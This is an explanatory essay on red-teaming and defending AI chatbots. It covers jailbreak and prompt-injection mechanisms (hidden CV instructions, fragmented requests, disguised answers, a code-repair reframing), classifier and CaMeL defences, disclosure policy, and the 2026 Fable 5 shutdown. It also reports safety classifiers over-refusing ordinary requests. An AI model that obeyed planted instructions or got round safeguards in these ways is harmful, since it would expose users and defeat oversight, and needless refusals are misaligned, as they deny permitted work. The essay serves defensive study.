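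Experts miss these signs. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence that a top security conference had accepted. Its developers claimed that it read more than 60% of handwritten digits correctly even when an attacker could change every pixel by half the range from black to white. Changes that large can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no defence could identify the digit correctly more than about 10% of the time. Carlini changed one line of the test code and the accuracy fell to zero. The developers revised the defence twice, and he broke each revision by changing one line.

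The evaluation report should give success rates for different numbers of attempts and for each kind of harm. It should also state how many ordinary tasks the system still completes, because a chatbot can block every attack by refusing every request. People should have checked a sample of the automated judge's verdicts. The report should also name the exact model version. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance can fall as well as rise from one version to the next, and advises operators not to rely on the previous version's results even after a minor upgrade.

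Finally, outsiders must be able to attack the defence, through published code or at least access to a working copy, because Schneier's law applies to developers of these defences as much as to inventors of ciphers.

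## What it means to fix a weakness in a chatbot

Testers who attack a defence properly usually find attacks that beat it. The case for studying attackers then depends on whether defenders can use those attacks to build better defences. For a chatbot, that depends largely on the scope of the repair, which may block a single attack, block a class of similar attacks, or change the design feature that makes the whole class possible.

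The CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate could be countered in three ways. The recruiter could add the instruction to a list of forbidden phrases, which would stop only people who copy it. The model's provider could train the model on thousands of planted instructions until it ignored most of them, however worded. This would address the whole class of attack, though incompletely. Or the recruiter could change the design so that the model's score only decides the order in which a person reads the CVs. A hidden instruction might still move a CV up the pile, but it couldn't get anyone an interview.

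Fixing one weakness can leave almost all others of the same kind in place. In *Why I attack*, Carlini recalls that his first research project examined popular Chrome extensions and found that over half were vulnerable. The developers fixed the faults his team reported, but those fixes didn't protect extensions that the team hadn't examined or that nobody had written yet.

A good design can block attacks that nobody has found. In 2008 software makers rushed to repair DNS, the system that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, after the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to attack it. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's DNS program, written in 2000, needed no repair. Schneier on Security's *Lesson From the DNS Bug* explains that Bernstein had recognised a general class of attacks and chosen a design that protected against all of them, even though he hadn't discovered Kaminsky's attack.

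### How patchable a weakness is

Carlini places weaknesses on a scale from patchable to unpatchable. A fault in a website is at the patchable end because the owner can correct it for every visitor at once. A break in a widely used cipher is at the other end. People can switch to a new cipher, but anyone who has saved messages encrypted with the old one can now read them.

A weakness that is easy to repair can also stay open because nobody is there to repair it. As a student at Berkeley, Carlini found that he could change other students' enrolment if they visited a web page he controlled. The faults were ordinary, but everyone who had built the system had left the university.

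Weaknesses in AI systems fall all along this scale.

| Weakness | Possible repair | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty link filter in a hosted assistant, as in EchoLeak | The provider corrects the code on its servers | Data that attackers have already taken |
| A jailbreak of a hosted model | The provider adds a filter or retrains the model | Variants that the repair misses |
| Memorised text in a hosted model | The provider blocks the known ways of extracting it | The text, until the provider replaces the model |
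| A jailbreak of a model with released weights | The developer publishes a safer version | Every copy of the old version |

Providers of hosted chatbots have a large advantage over most software makers because they can deliver a fix to every user at once, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. Microsoft has to wait for customers to install a Windows repair, and some take months. A developer who has released a model's weights can't update every copy, because people can keep the old version for as long as they like.

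A weakness is harder to fix in a model than in ordinary software. A programmer can usually trace a fault to particular lines of code, change them, and explain why the fault is gone. A jailbreak works because of what a model has learned, which is spread over billions of parameters, so there is no faulty line to correct. The provider can train the model further, but this may change its behaviour elsewhere, and the provider can only find out whether the weakness is gone by attacking the model again.

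Nobody has a full specification to check the model against, either. Overwriting the billing records is plainly a fault in a program, but whether a chatbot's answer about a poison is a fault can depend on who is asking, how detailed the answer is and what else the person has learned. Rando and colleagues call the defences ad hoc because none gives a level of security that anyone can calculate, and they blame this partly on the lack of a specification.

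Replacing a model can also disrupt the software that depends on it. Evtimov and colleagues found that some programs depended on a model's outputs following a particular pattern, so engineers had to run the old model alongside the new one until they had enough new data. In the meantime, the old model's weaknesses could still be exploited. They advised leaving the model alone and guarding it with separate defences that engineers can update quickly. Chatbot providers do much the same when they add a safety classifier.

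### Why prompt injection lacks a fix like the one for SQL injection

Parameterised queries fix the whole class of SQL injection flaws. David C points out that other classic faults have similar remedies. For instance, some processors tag each area of memory with its purpose, which keeps data and instructions apart.

Hardy could repair his compiler with tokens, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a remedy. He prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Nobody can make a model reliably keep track of whose instructions it is following, so he advises designers to assume that it will sometimes follow the wrong ones and to limit the damage. Lists of forbidden phrases are little use, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

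One simple rule, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from somebody should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then lose access to any tool a stranger shouldn't use. This protects against instructions no one has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

Even a good fix can take a long time to spread. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few had protection. Safer methods became the default only after a decade of breaches. He worries that companies are now putting language models into most of their software in the same way.

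### Whether finding and patching holes achieves anything

Some security engineers have long thought that searching for holes is a waste of effort. In 2005 Marcus Ranum listed "penetrate and patch" among the six dumbest ideas in computer security, in an essay that the forum post *What we wish MS had learned in 2005* quotes at length. If the method worked, he argued, Microsoft's Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of two or three repairs a month. Repairs make a badly designed program tougher, but it is still badly designed. He contrasted such programs with mail servers such as Postfix and qmail, which were built from separate parts with limited permissions and had very few security bugs.

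Ranum is right about design, but his example doesn't show that studying attacks is useless. Bernstein started writing qmail in 1995 because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. He had concluded that Sendmail's design turned any small bug in 41,000 lines of code into a major risk, and he used what he had learned from its holes to design qmail.

Eric Rescorla made a more careful version of the objection in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He reasoned that repairing a hole helps only if a criminal would otherwise have found the same one. That is unlikely if a program has a huge number of holes, and the next criminal will find a different one. Announcing the repair also tells every attacker about a hole that many people haven't yet closed.

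He put this as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that criminals would find the hole themselves, C_priv the cost of attacks while only they know about it, and C_pub the cost of attacks after everyone knows. Announcing the hole reduces the expected damage only if

p (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If *p* is 5%, for example, the secret attacks would have to cost more than 19 times as much as the public ones. Rescorla then looked for signs that people were using up the supply of holes, which would make *p* larger. At best, his data fitted a slow decline in the rate of discovery, and he couldn't rule out that the rate was constant.

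The supply of weaknesses affects how many tries an attacker needs. Suppose a system has 1,000 weaknesses, and each try has a one in a million chance of hitting any particular one. Each try then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting some weakness, so the attacker needs about 1,000 tries on average.

| Repair | Weaknesses left | Average number of tries | Increase in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
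| 50 separate weaknesses | 950 | 1,053 | About 5% |
| One class of 900 | 100 | 10,000 | Tenfold |

A team could spend a year finding and repairing those 50 weaknesses and hardly slow the attacker down. Removing a class of 900 would slow the attacker noticeably, and the team may need to find only a few of the 900 to work out what they all have in common.

The calculation assumes, as Rescorla did, that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, which makes repairing them one at a time seem less useful than it is. If 50 of the 1,000 weaknesses were each 100 times easier to find than the rest, friendly testers and attackers would probably both find those first. Removing them would raise the attacker's effort more than sixfold. Repairing a published jailbreak is worthwhile for a similar reason, because many attackers only copy existing attacks.

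Better data also went against Rescorla. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced each of 140 weaknesses back to the version that introduced it, which Rescorla couldn't do reliably with his database. Among weaknesses already present in May 1998, they counted 58 reports in the first half of the next seven and a half years and 28 in the second. They estimated that people had found about two-thirds of those original weaknesses by the end of the period.

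Progress was slow, though. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old weaknesses, and new code kept adding more. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people had looked, so part of the fall might reflect less searching. But a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues found the same trend. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine, and concluded that both had become more secure, although newer code was not necessarily safer than old code. Firefox is a fair counterexample to Ranum's, since it is a large browser with a long record of security holes.

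AI may greatly speed up finding and fixing software weaknesses. According to *Entries Tagged "patching"* on the blog Schneier on Security, Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 weaknesses in Firefox and has fixed them. That is about a sixth of the 1,630 that Shi and colleagues had collected for the browser over nine years. Attackers can also search with AI, so how much it helps defenders depends on how quickly each side acts.

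A chatbot's weaknesses may never run out in this way. OpenBSD has a finite number of faulty lines, so each correction leaves one fewer, but a jailbreak can be reworded in any number of ways. After OpenAI blocked every jailbreak that the AI Security Institute had reported in GPT-5.6, the Institute still expected to find similar ones. Chatbots may be close to Rescorla's worst case, in which fixing individual weaknesses barely reduces the number left.

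Rescorla's C_pub, the harm from attacks after a weakness is disclosed, is large because people are slow to install repairs. He wrote that more automatic patching would strengthen the case for disclosure. If a provider repairs a hosted chatbot before anyone publishes the attack, no unrepaired copies remain for attackers to use, so C_pub is close to zero. Even a small chance that criminals would have found the weakness then justifies the repair, though it may not justify the cost of searching for the weakness. For released weights, C_pub stays high because the old copies remain vulnerable.

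### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented attempts to use knowledge of jailbreaks to defend against them as a class. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which adds two safety classifiers, both language models, to a chatbot. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it, estimates after each token whether the whole answer will be harmful, and can stop it partway through.

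The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, while help with acquiring restricted chemicals is blocked. The list gives the developers some of the specification that a chatbot otherwise lacks, and they can change it when a new threat appears.

To train the classifiers, the team had a model without refusal training write requests and answers of both kinds. Software then translated and paraphrased them and wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques. The team also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it invent new ones. They added a lot of ordinary harmless text so that the classifiers would learn what not to block. Much of this training material exists only because people had studied jailbreaks.

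Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 people, and about 183 of them actively took part, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours. To win the full prize, a tester had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

None of the 113 reports met this standard for all ten questions, though nine met it for more than six. When the team required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report had answers to more than five that met the requirement. The most successful testers mostly scored well without getting much dangerous help, either by rewording the questions until they were nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to contain the expected terms. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a fault in the surrounding software,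 which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier was triggered.

The team later reran a random sample of the testers' prompts to see what each part of the defense contributed. With refusal training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the classifier on requests cut this to 2%, and adding the one on answers cut it to 0.5%.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version aimed only at chemical weapons and tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks.

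| Measure | Without classifiers | With the practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | Under 5% |
| Extra refusals of ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The human testers spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, never the practical version, though people often quote those hours together with these figures. The low refusal figure also depends on the narrow subject. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Refusals rose more for harmless chemistry questions than for other questions, so the increase mostly affected people such as students and chemists.

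*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two further kinds of jailbreak that succeeded against the first design. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a request through harmless text and had the chatbot put them together. Others had the chatbot disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. The classifier that checked answers couldn't detect the disguise because it had no access to the request.

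These attacks made the chatbot less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, because the large gap between the two lower scores suggested that attackers could find a version that weakened the chatbot less.

They used a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, rather than training the old classifiers on these examples. This removed the blind spot that the disguises exploited. The new classifier needed more compute, so they next put one that needed less in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final version, a probe reads the chatbot's internal state, which takes almost no extra compute because the chatbot has already computed that state. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and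 the system then combines their scores.

Paid testers attacked each version. The table below counts a jailbreak as serious if it got the chatbot to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
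| One classifier that reads both together | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large, but the gain in security is less certain because there were so few jailbreaks. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks on average, and there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The team also changed the questions and the payments between tests. Still, all three newer versions did better than the first.

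Cunningham and colleagues compare their false refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the fall therefore came before the new design.

Four of the 13 serious jailbreaks in the first row got the chatbot to answer all eight questions, and testers took 27 hours on average to find one of these. Testers then spent about 1,700 hours on the final version and found no jailbreak that got all eight answers. But the paid testers had also found none against the version in the third row, and experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final version's result came out in January 2026. A month later, the AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, its automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, so it's uncertain how long the result will hold.

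These classifiers are good evidence that attack research can improve a defence without making the chatbot refuse more harmless requests. They make a class of attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but because they are learned models, they can't rule those attacks out.

### CaMeL

Some defences try to rule attacks out by design. David C names a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications to take this approach to prompt injection. Their system, CaMeL, limits what an attacker can achieve by fooling the language model, but the model remains as easy to fool as before. Carlini and Tramèr, who had spent years breaking other people's defences, helped design it.

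CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request but no outside text, and turns the request into a short program that lists the steps to take. The reading model handles emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return information for the program to use. Conventional software runs the program.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send an invoice to the address in a supplier's latest email. The planning model writes a program with three steps: fetch the email, have the reading model find the address in it, and send the invoice to that address. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the company's contracts, that instruction may completely control the reading model's output, but the reading model cannot forward anything. The planning model finished the program before the email was fetched, and the program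 has no step for forwarding contracts.

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart, as a parameterised query does, so the protection doesn't depend on the model distinguishing them.

An attacker can still tamper with the information a fixed program uses. Someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox could replace the address with their own, and the program would send the invoice there without any change to its steps. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of information with where it came from and who may see it. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a security policy. A policy might let the program send invoices to people in the user's address book but require the user's approval for anyone else. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, a term from the same tradition in computer security as Hardy's tokens.

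CaMeL therefore guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the program and that information can't go anywhere the policy forbids. This holds for any wording of an attack, including wordings nobody has tried, provided that the software has no faults and the policy is right. Someone has to write that policy, and one that is too loose will allow a theft even when CaMeL works as intended, while one that is too strict may require approval so often that users stop reading the requests.

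CaMeL's guarantee does not cover every attack. A planted instruction can still make the reading model return a false summary, which the user may believe. Information can also leak indirectly, for instance if the number of times a step repeats depends on a secret and an outsider can see that number. Spectre got around the proof for seL4 in a similar way. CaMeL also does not prevent jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trusted.

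The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work, with its guarantees in force, while the same kind of agent without a defence completed 84%. This loss is modest compared with that from some of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, which roughly halved the number of completed tasks without providing any guarantees.

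The average doesn't show which tasks suffer. CaMeL works well for requests whose steps are clear from the start, like sending the invoice. It works poorly when the agent can't know what to do until it has read something, as when a user tells it to do whatever a colleague asks for in an email. Here the user wants the agent to take instructions from outside text, so a system that prevents this also prevents the agent from doing its job. The user can either read the email and type out the steps, or give up the guarantee and let the agent follow the email.

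## Who should be told about an attack, and when

A provider can fix a weakness only after learning about it, and the person who finds it often works for somebody else. That person can tell the provider, other companies whose models may share the weakness, a government, or the public. Many people who argue for studying attacks also want the results published so that all defenders can learn from them. Attackers can read them too, so the argument for publishing needs evidence beyond what supports studying attacks.

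### Hobbs and the London locks

Locksmiths argued about disclosure in 1851, when the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition. He picked a Chubb detector lock, which was designed to jam when tampered with, in about 25 minutes. The Bramah company had displayed a lock in its shop window for decades and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened it in 51 hours spread over 16 days and won the money.

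Some people complained that Hobbs was teaching burglars. The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which Charles Tomlinson edited largely from Hobbs's material, replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". It added that honest people needed to know when a lock was weaker than believed, because dishonest people would probably be the first to exploit the weakness.

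The reply assumes that thieves already know the method and that owners can act once they hear of it. The first assumption is doubtful, at least for the Bramah lock, because nobody had claimed the prize before Hobbs and he needed more than two weeks with the lock. The second was true for owners who could afford a better lock.

Computer security researchers handle a newly found weakness in three main ways. In full disclosure, the researcher publishes everything at once, whether or not a repair exists. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the weakness privately and publishes after the owner has had time to fix it, often 90 days. In the third, the researcher withholds the finding, sometimes even from the owner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe coordinated disclosure as a compromise that researchers and software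 companies reached after a long struggle. Since 1988, the American coordination centre CERT/CC has received reports, arranged repairs among the affected companies and then published advisories.

A researcher can also publish only part of the information. With a jailbreak, the provider needs the exact text to reproduce the fault, but other researchers can usually work from a description of the mechanism. The public may need to know only that the model has a universal jailbreak, and hardly anyone needs to see the harmful answers.

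### Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying the habits of computer security. In their account, the harm from publishing depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit depends on how much effort defenders put into finding a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Ordinary software flaws tend to have good solutions that spread easily, because a company can write one patch and copy it to every machine. Other weaknesses can't be patched, so if somebody publishes a better way to fake a relative's voice on the telephone, no update can make people harder to fool.

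Some attackers learn from others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can get help with weapons and plan attacks. Trainees don't have to discover jailbreaks themselves, so a published one may give them an ability they would otherwise lack. The Victorian reply that rogues already know it all is weakest for attackers like these.

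People who favour publication answer that defenders also learn from it. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers partly on jailbreak techniques that others had described, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Publication also warns other providers whose models have the same weakness and embarrasses companies that ignore private reports.

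Private sharing could achieve much of this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to exchange information about such weaknesses. But private sharing leaves out academics and small developers, and puts no public pressure on anyone. To put pressure on a developer, people need to know that its model failed and that it did nothing, but they don't need the text that made the model fail. The replies therefore support publishing a good deal about jailbreaks, but seldom a jailbreak that the provider hasn't yet blocked.

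### How often somebody else finds the same weakness

Keeping a weakness secret protects people only until somebody else finds it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how soon that happens in ordinary software and got different answers.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined data on more than 200 exploits that their owners had kept secret. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying weaknesses in a typical year, and less than 1% over 90 days. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 weaknesses in browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. It estimated that 15% to 20% were found by a second person or group within a year. For Android, the share reached 20% within 90 days.

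Much of the difference comes from the two samples. RAND's exploits came from specialists who wanted weaknesses that would stay secret, and a rediscovery counted only if the second finder made it public. Herr and colleagues studied weaknesses that people had reported to software makers, many of them in programs that many researchers were examining at once. Neither study could count criminals who found a weakness and told nobody, so both may understate the risk of waiting.

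The choice between these rates matters in Rescorla's inequality, which compares the harm from secret attacks with the harm from public ones. If criminals would find 5.7% of weaknesses themselves, disclosure is worthwhile only when secret attacks would do about 17 times as much harm as public ones. At 20%, the threshold falls to four times as much.

Even at the highest rate of rediscovery, giving a provider some time is safer than publishing at once. Suppose a repair takes 90 days. If the researcher publishes at once, attackers have the method for all 90 days. If the researcher waits, and someone else finds a fifth of such weaknesses in that time, the other four fifths stay secret until the repair. But waiting helps only if the provider is working on a repair. If it ignores the report, waiting gives other people longer to find the weakness, so coordinated disclosure needs a deadline.

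These rates are only a loose guide for jailbreaks, because an attacker can use any jailbreak that works and doesn't need to find the same one as the researcher. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 with a basic set of attacks cost about $58. When jailbreaks are that easy to find, keeping one secret protects almost nobody. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same attacks, so a researcher who found a universal jailbreak of either would have much more reason to keep it from the public until the provider had blocked it.

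### Letting the repair set the date

If a weakness is easy to patch, the timing is fairly simple, because the researcher can tell the provider, wait for the fix and then publish. Carlini and his colleagues gave OpenAI time to respond before they published two methods, one for extracting ChatGPT's training data and one for copying part of a model. Other researchers could then study both in detail.

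When nobody can patch the flaw an attack exploits, the right choice may be to publish quickly or not at all, depending on whether the people at risk can do anything with the information. Carlini wanted to publish the attack on Glaze quickly because artists were still relying on the tool and could stop. But if someone finds a way to get real help with a biological weapon from a model with released weights, the possible victims can't protect themselves by reading about it, and nobody can recall the copies of the model.

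| Weakness | Whom to tell first | When to publish the method |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty filter in a hosted assistant | The provider | Once the repair is running |
| A jailbreak of a hosted model | The provider, and others whose models it works on | After the repair, leaving out exact texts that could be reworded |
| A dangerous jailbreak of released weights | The developer, companies that host the model, and governments | Perhaps never, though people should soon hear that the weakness exists |
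| A way to remove protection from artists' pictures | The tool's developer | Quickly, so that artists can stop relying on it |

Researchers should wait longer before publishing an attack when many organisations may have to install the same fix. Microsoft describes a weakness in the checks meant to catch dangerous protein sequences, which could miss sequences that AI had redesigned. The company worked with gene synthesis firms, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to create and distribute patches, and delayed publication until most had adopted them. Even one firm without the patch could still have filled a dangerous order.

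### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government received a finding about a jailbreak, and within days the model was offline worldwide. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

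Researchers at Amazon, one of those partners, found that they could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, they did this by presenting a security exercise as an ordinary request to repair code. WireByte's *US Bans Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, shared the findings with the White House.

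At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

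The government gave national security as its reason, but the letter contained no details. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, later gave a fuller account on X, which The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* summarises. Sacks wrote that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after he refused. The Executive Brief also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor's sources were anonymous, and it was unclear what evidence the officials had.

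Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor, already known and within reach of other public models. It objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a finding, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all of every leading developer's new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a law with a transparent, fair procedure.

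Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, found the same flaws as Fable 5. It also reported that all eight models it tried could produce the exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the demonstration gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

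This argument is strong for the examples in Amazon's report but weaker for the technique itself, because the same rewording might also have worked on code with vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product. The government published no evidence that the technique could do more. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, sided with Anthropic. Techzine also judged the jailbreak minor at most, though it admitted knowing few of the specifics.

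Officials had some reason to be alarmed. As The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out, Anthropic had spent months warning about what models of this class could do to computer security. Someone who believed those warnings would worry when a trusted company got past the safeguards within days of release. But a ban on foreign nationals was a strange response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used the same method.

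The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about excessive caution before the change.

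When the classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. So for the cases in Amazon's report, the repair made little difference to an attacker, while programmers got more false refusals. The repair may help more in harder cases that Opus 4.8 can't handle.

Only three days passed between release and shutdown, which left almost no time to fix the problem privately, as coordinated disclosure is meant to allow. Amazon's finding wasn't public, so the usual worry about helping attackers hardly applied. The problem was that the people who received the finding had no agreed way to decide how serious it was.

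### Rating a jailbreak

Ordinary software has a scale for rating the severity of vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Some people had already tried to build one for jailbreaks. *Quantifying the Unruly*, from 0DIN, a programme that pays for jailbreaks, proposed a score based on severity, flexibility and real-world impact.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak for cyberattacks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), using four criteria:

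- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

If the jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, the rating is 0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise the four scores together set a minimum rating. Reviewers may not lower it, but they may raise it, for example if the provider can't fix the problem quickly. In the draft's example, a jailbreak that found Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have rated highly in December 2021, before any other tool could detect the flaw, but would rate 0 today because every scanner finds the flaw.

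The Frontier Model Forum has since released a draft of a similar framework, version 1.0, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The framework scores nearly the same four things from 0 to 3 and rates jailbreaks from low to critical. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework before then.

A finished scale would help a provider and a government discuss the same report, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute over Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak added nothing to existing tools and would rate 0. An official who thought the technique could do more would have scored it higher on the first criterion, and the two sides would still have disagreed. They needed an independent test of the technique on harder code.

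The comparison with existing tools has another drawback when several companies' models share a serious jailbreak. Each company can point to the others and give its own a low score, even though attackers would lose something if all of them fixed it. Anthropic's draft also gives the lowest score for ease of discovery when a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential. Careful researchers' findings therefore get a lower rating, and possibly a slower fix, even though someone else may find the technique the next day.

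### Pliny's secret and Moonshot's silence

The hacker Pliny the Liberator, whose jailbreak claims about Fable 5 were disputed by Anthropic in June, claimed a universal jailbreak in 2026 but withheld the method. This kept criminals from copying it, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the claim was true, and a provider can't fix a weakness without knowing how it is exploited. It would be better to show the method to the provider, or to a third party that both sides trust, and let them publicly confirm the result without revealing the details.

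In July 2026 the security company Mindgard jailbroke two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, which then gave advice on biological weapons and assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July to report this and followed up a week later. Mindgard published a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment in September.

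Moonshot then told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was reviewing the matter and was talking to Mindgard. It told Mindgard that its models had refused such requests at a high rate in its own tests. That is consistent with Mindgard's finding, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply with a jailbreak. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* adds that Mindgard didn't establish whether the models' advice would work, so we know that the safeguards failed but not how dangerous the failure was.

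An immediate answer might not have helped much with the advice on weapons, because Kimi models have open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 27 July, the day of Mindgard's first email, as the date by which Moonshot planned to release K3's weights. Moonshot could have chosen to postpone the release if it had heard earlier, but after the release no fix could reach copies that people had downloaded. Mindgard also believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computers running it and connect to the internet. Moonshot could fix that on any machines it controls, so seven weeks of silence left the problem open for no good reason.

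Publicity worked after private reports had failed, much as defenders of full disclosure would have predicted. But it took a call from the BBC, and most researchers can't count on that kind of press attention.

### Legal risk and places to report

Researchers may also hesitate to report an attack because they fear being punished for finding it. Trying to get harmful answers from a chatbot usually breaks the provider's terms of use. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and companies can also sue under it. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and a court might not agree that someone who asks a chatbot about nerve agents is looking for a security flaw. The provider is more likely to ban the researcher, which can end a study halfway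 through.

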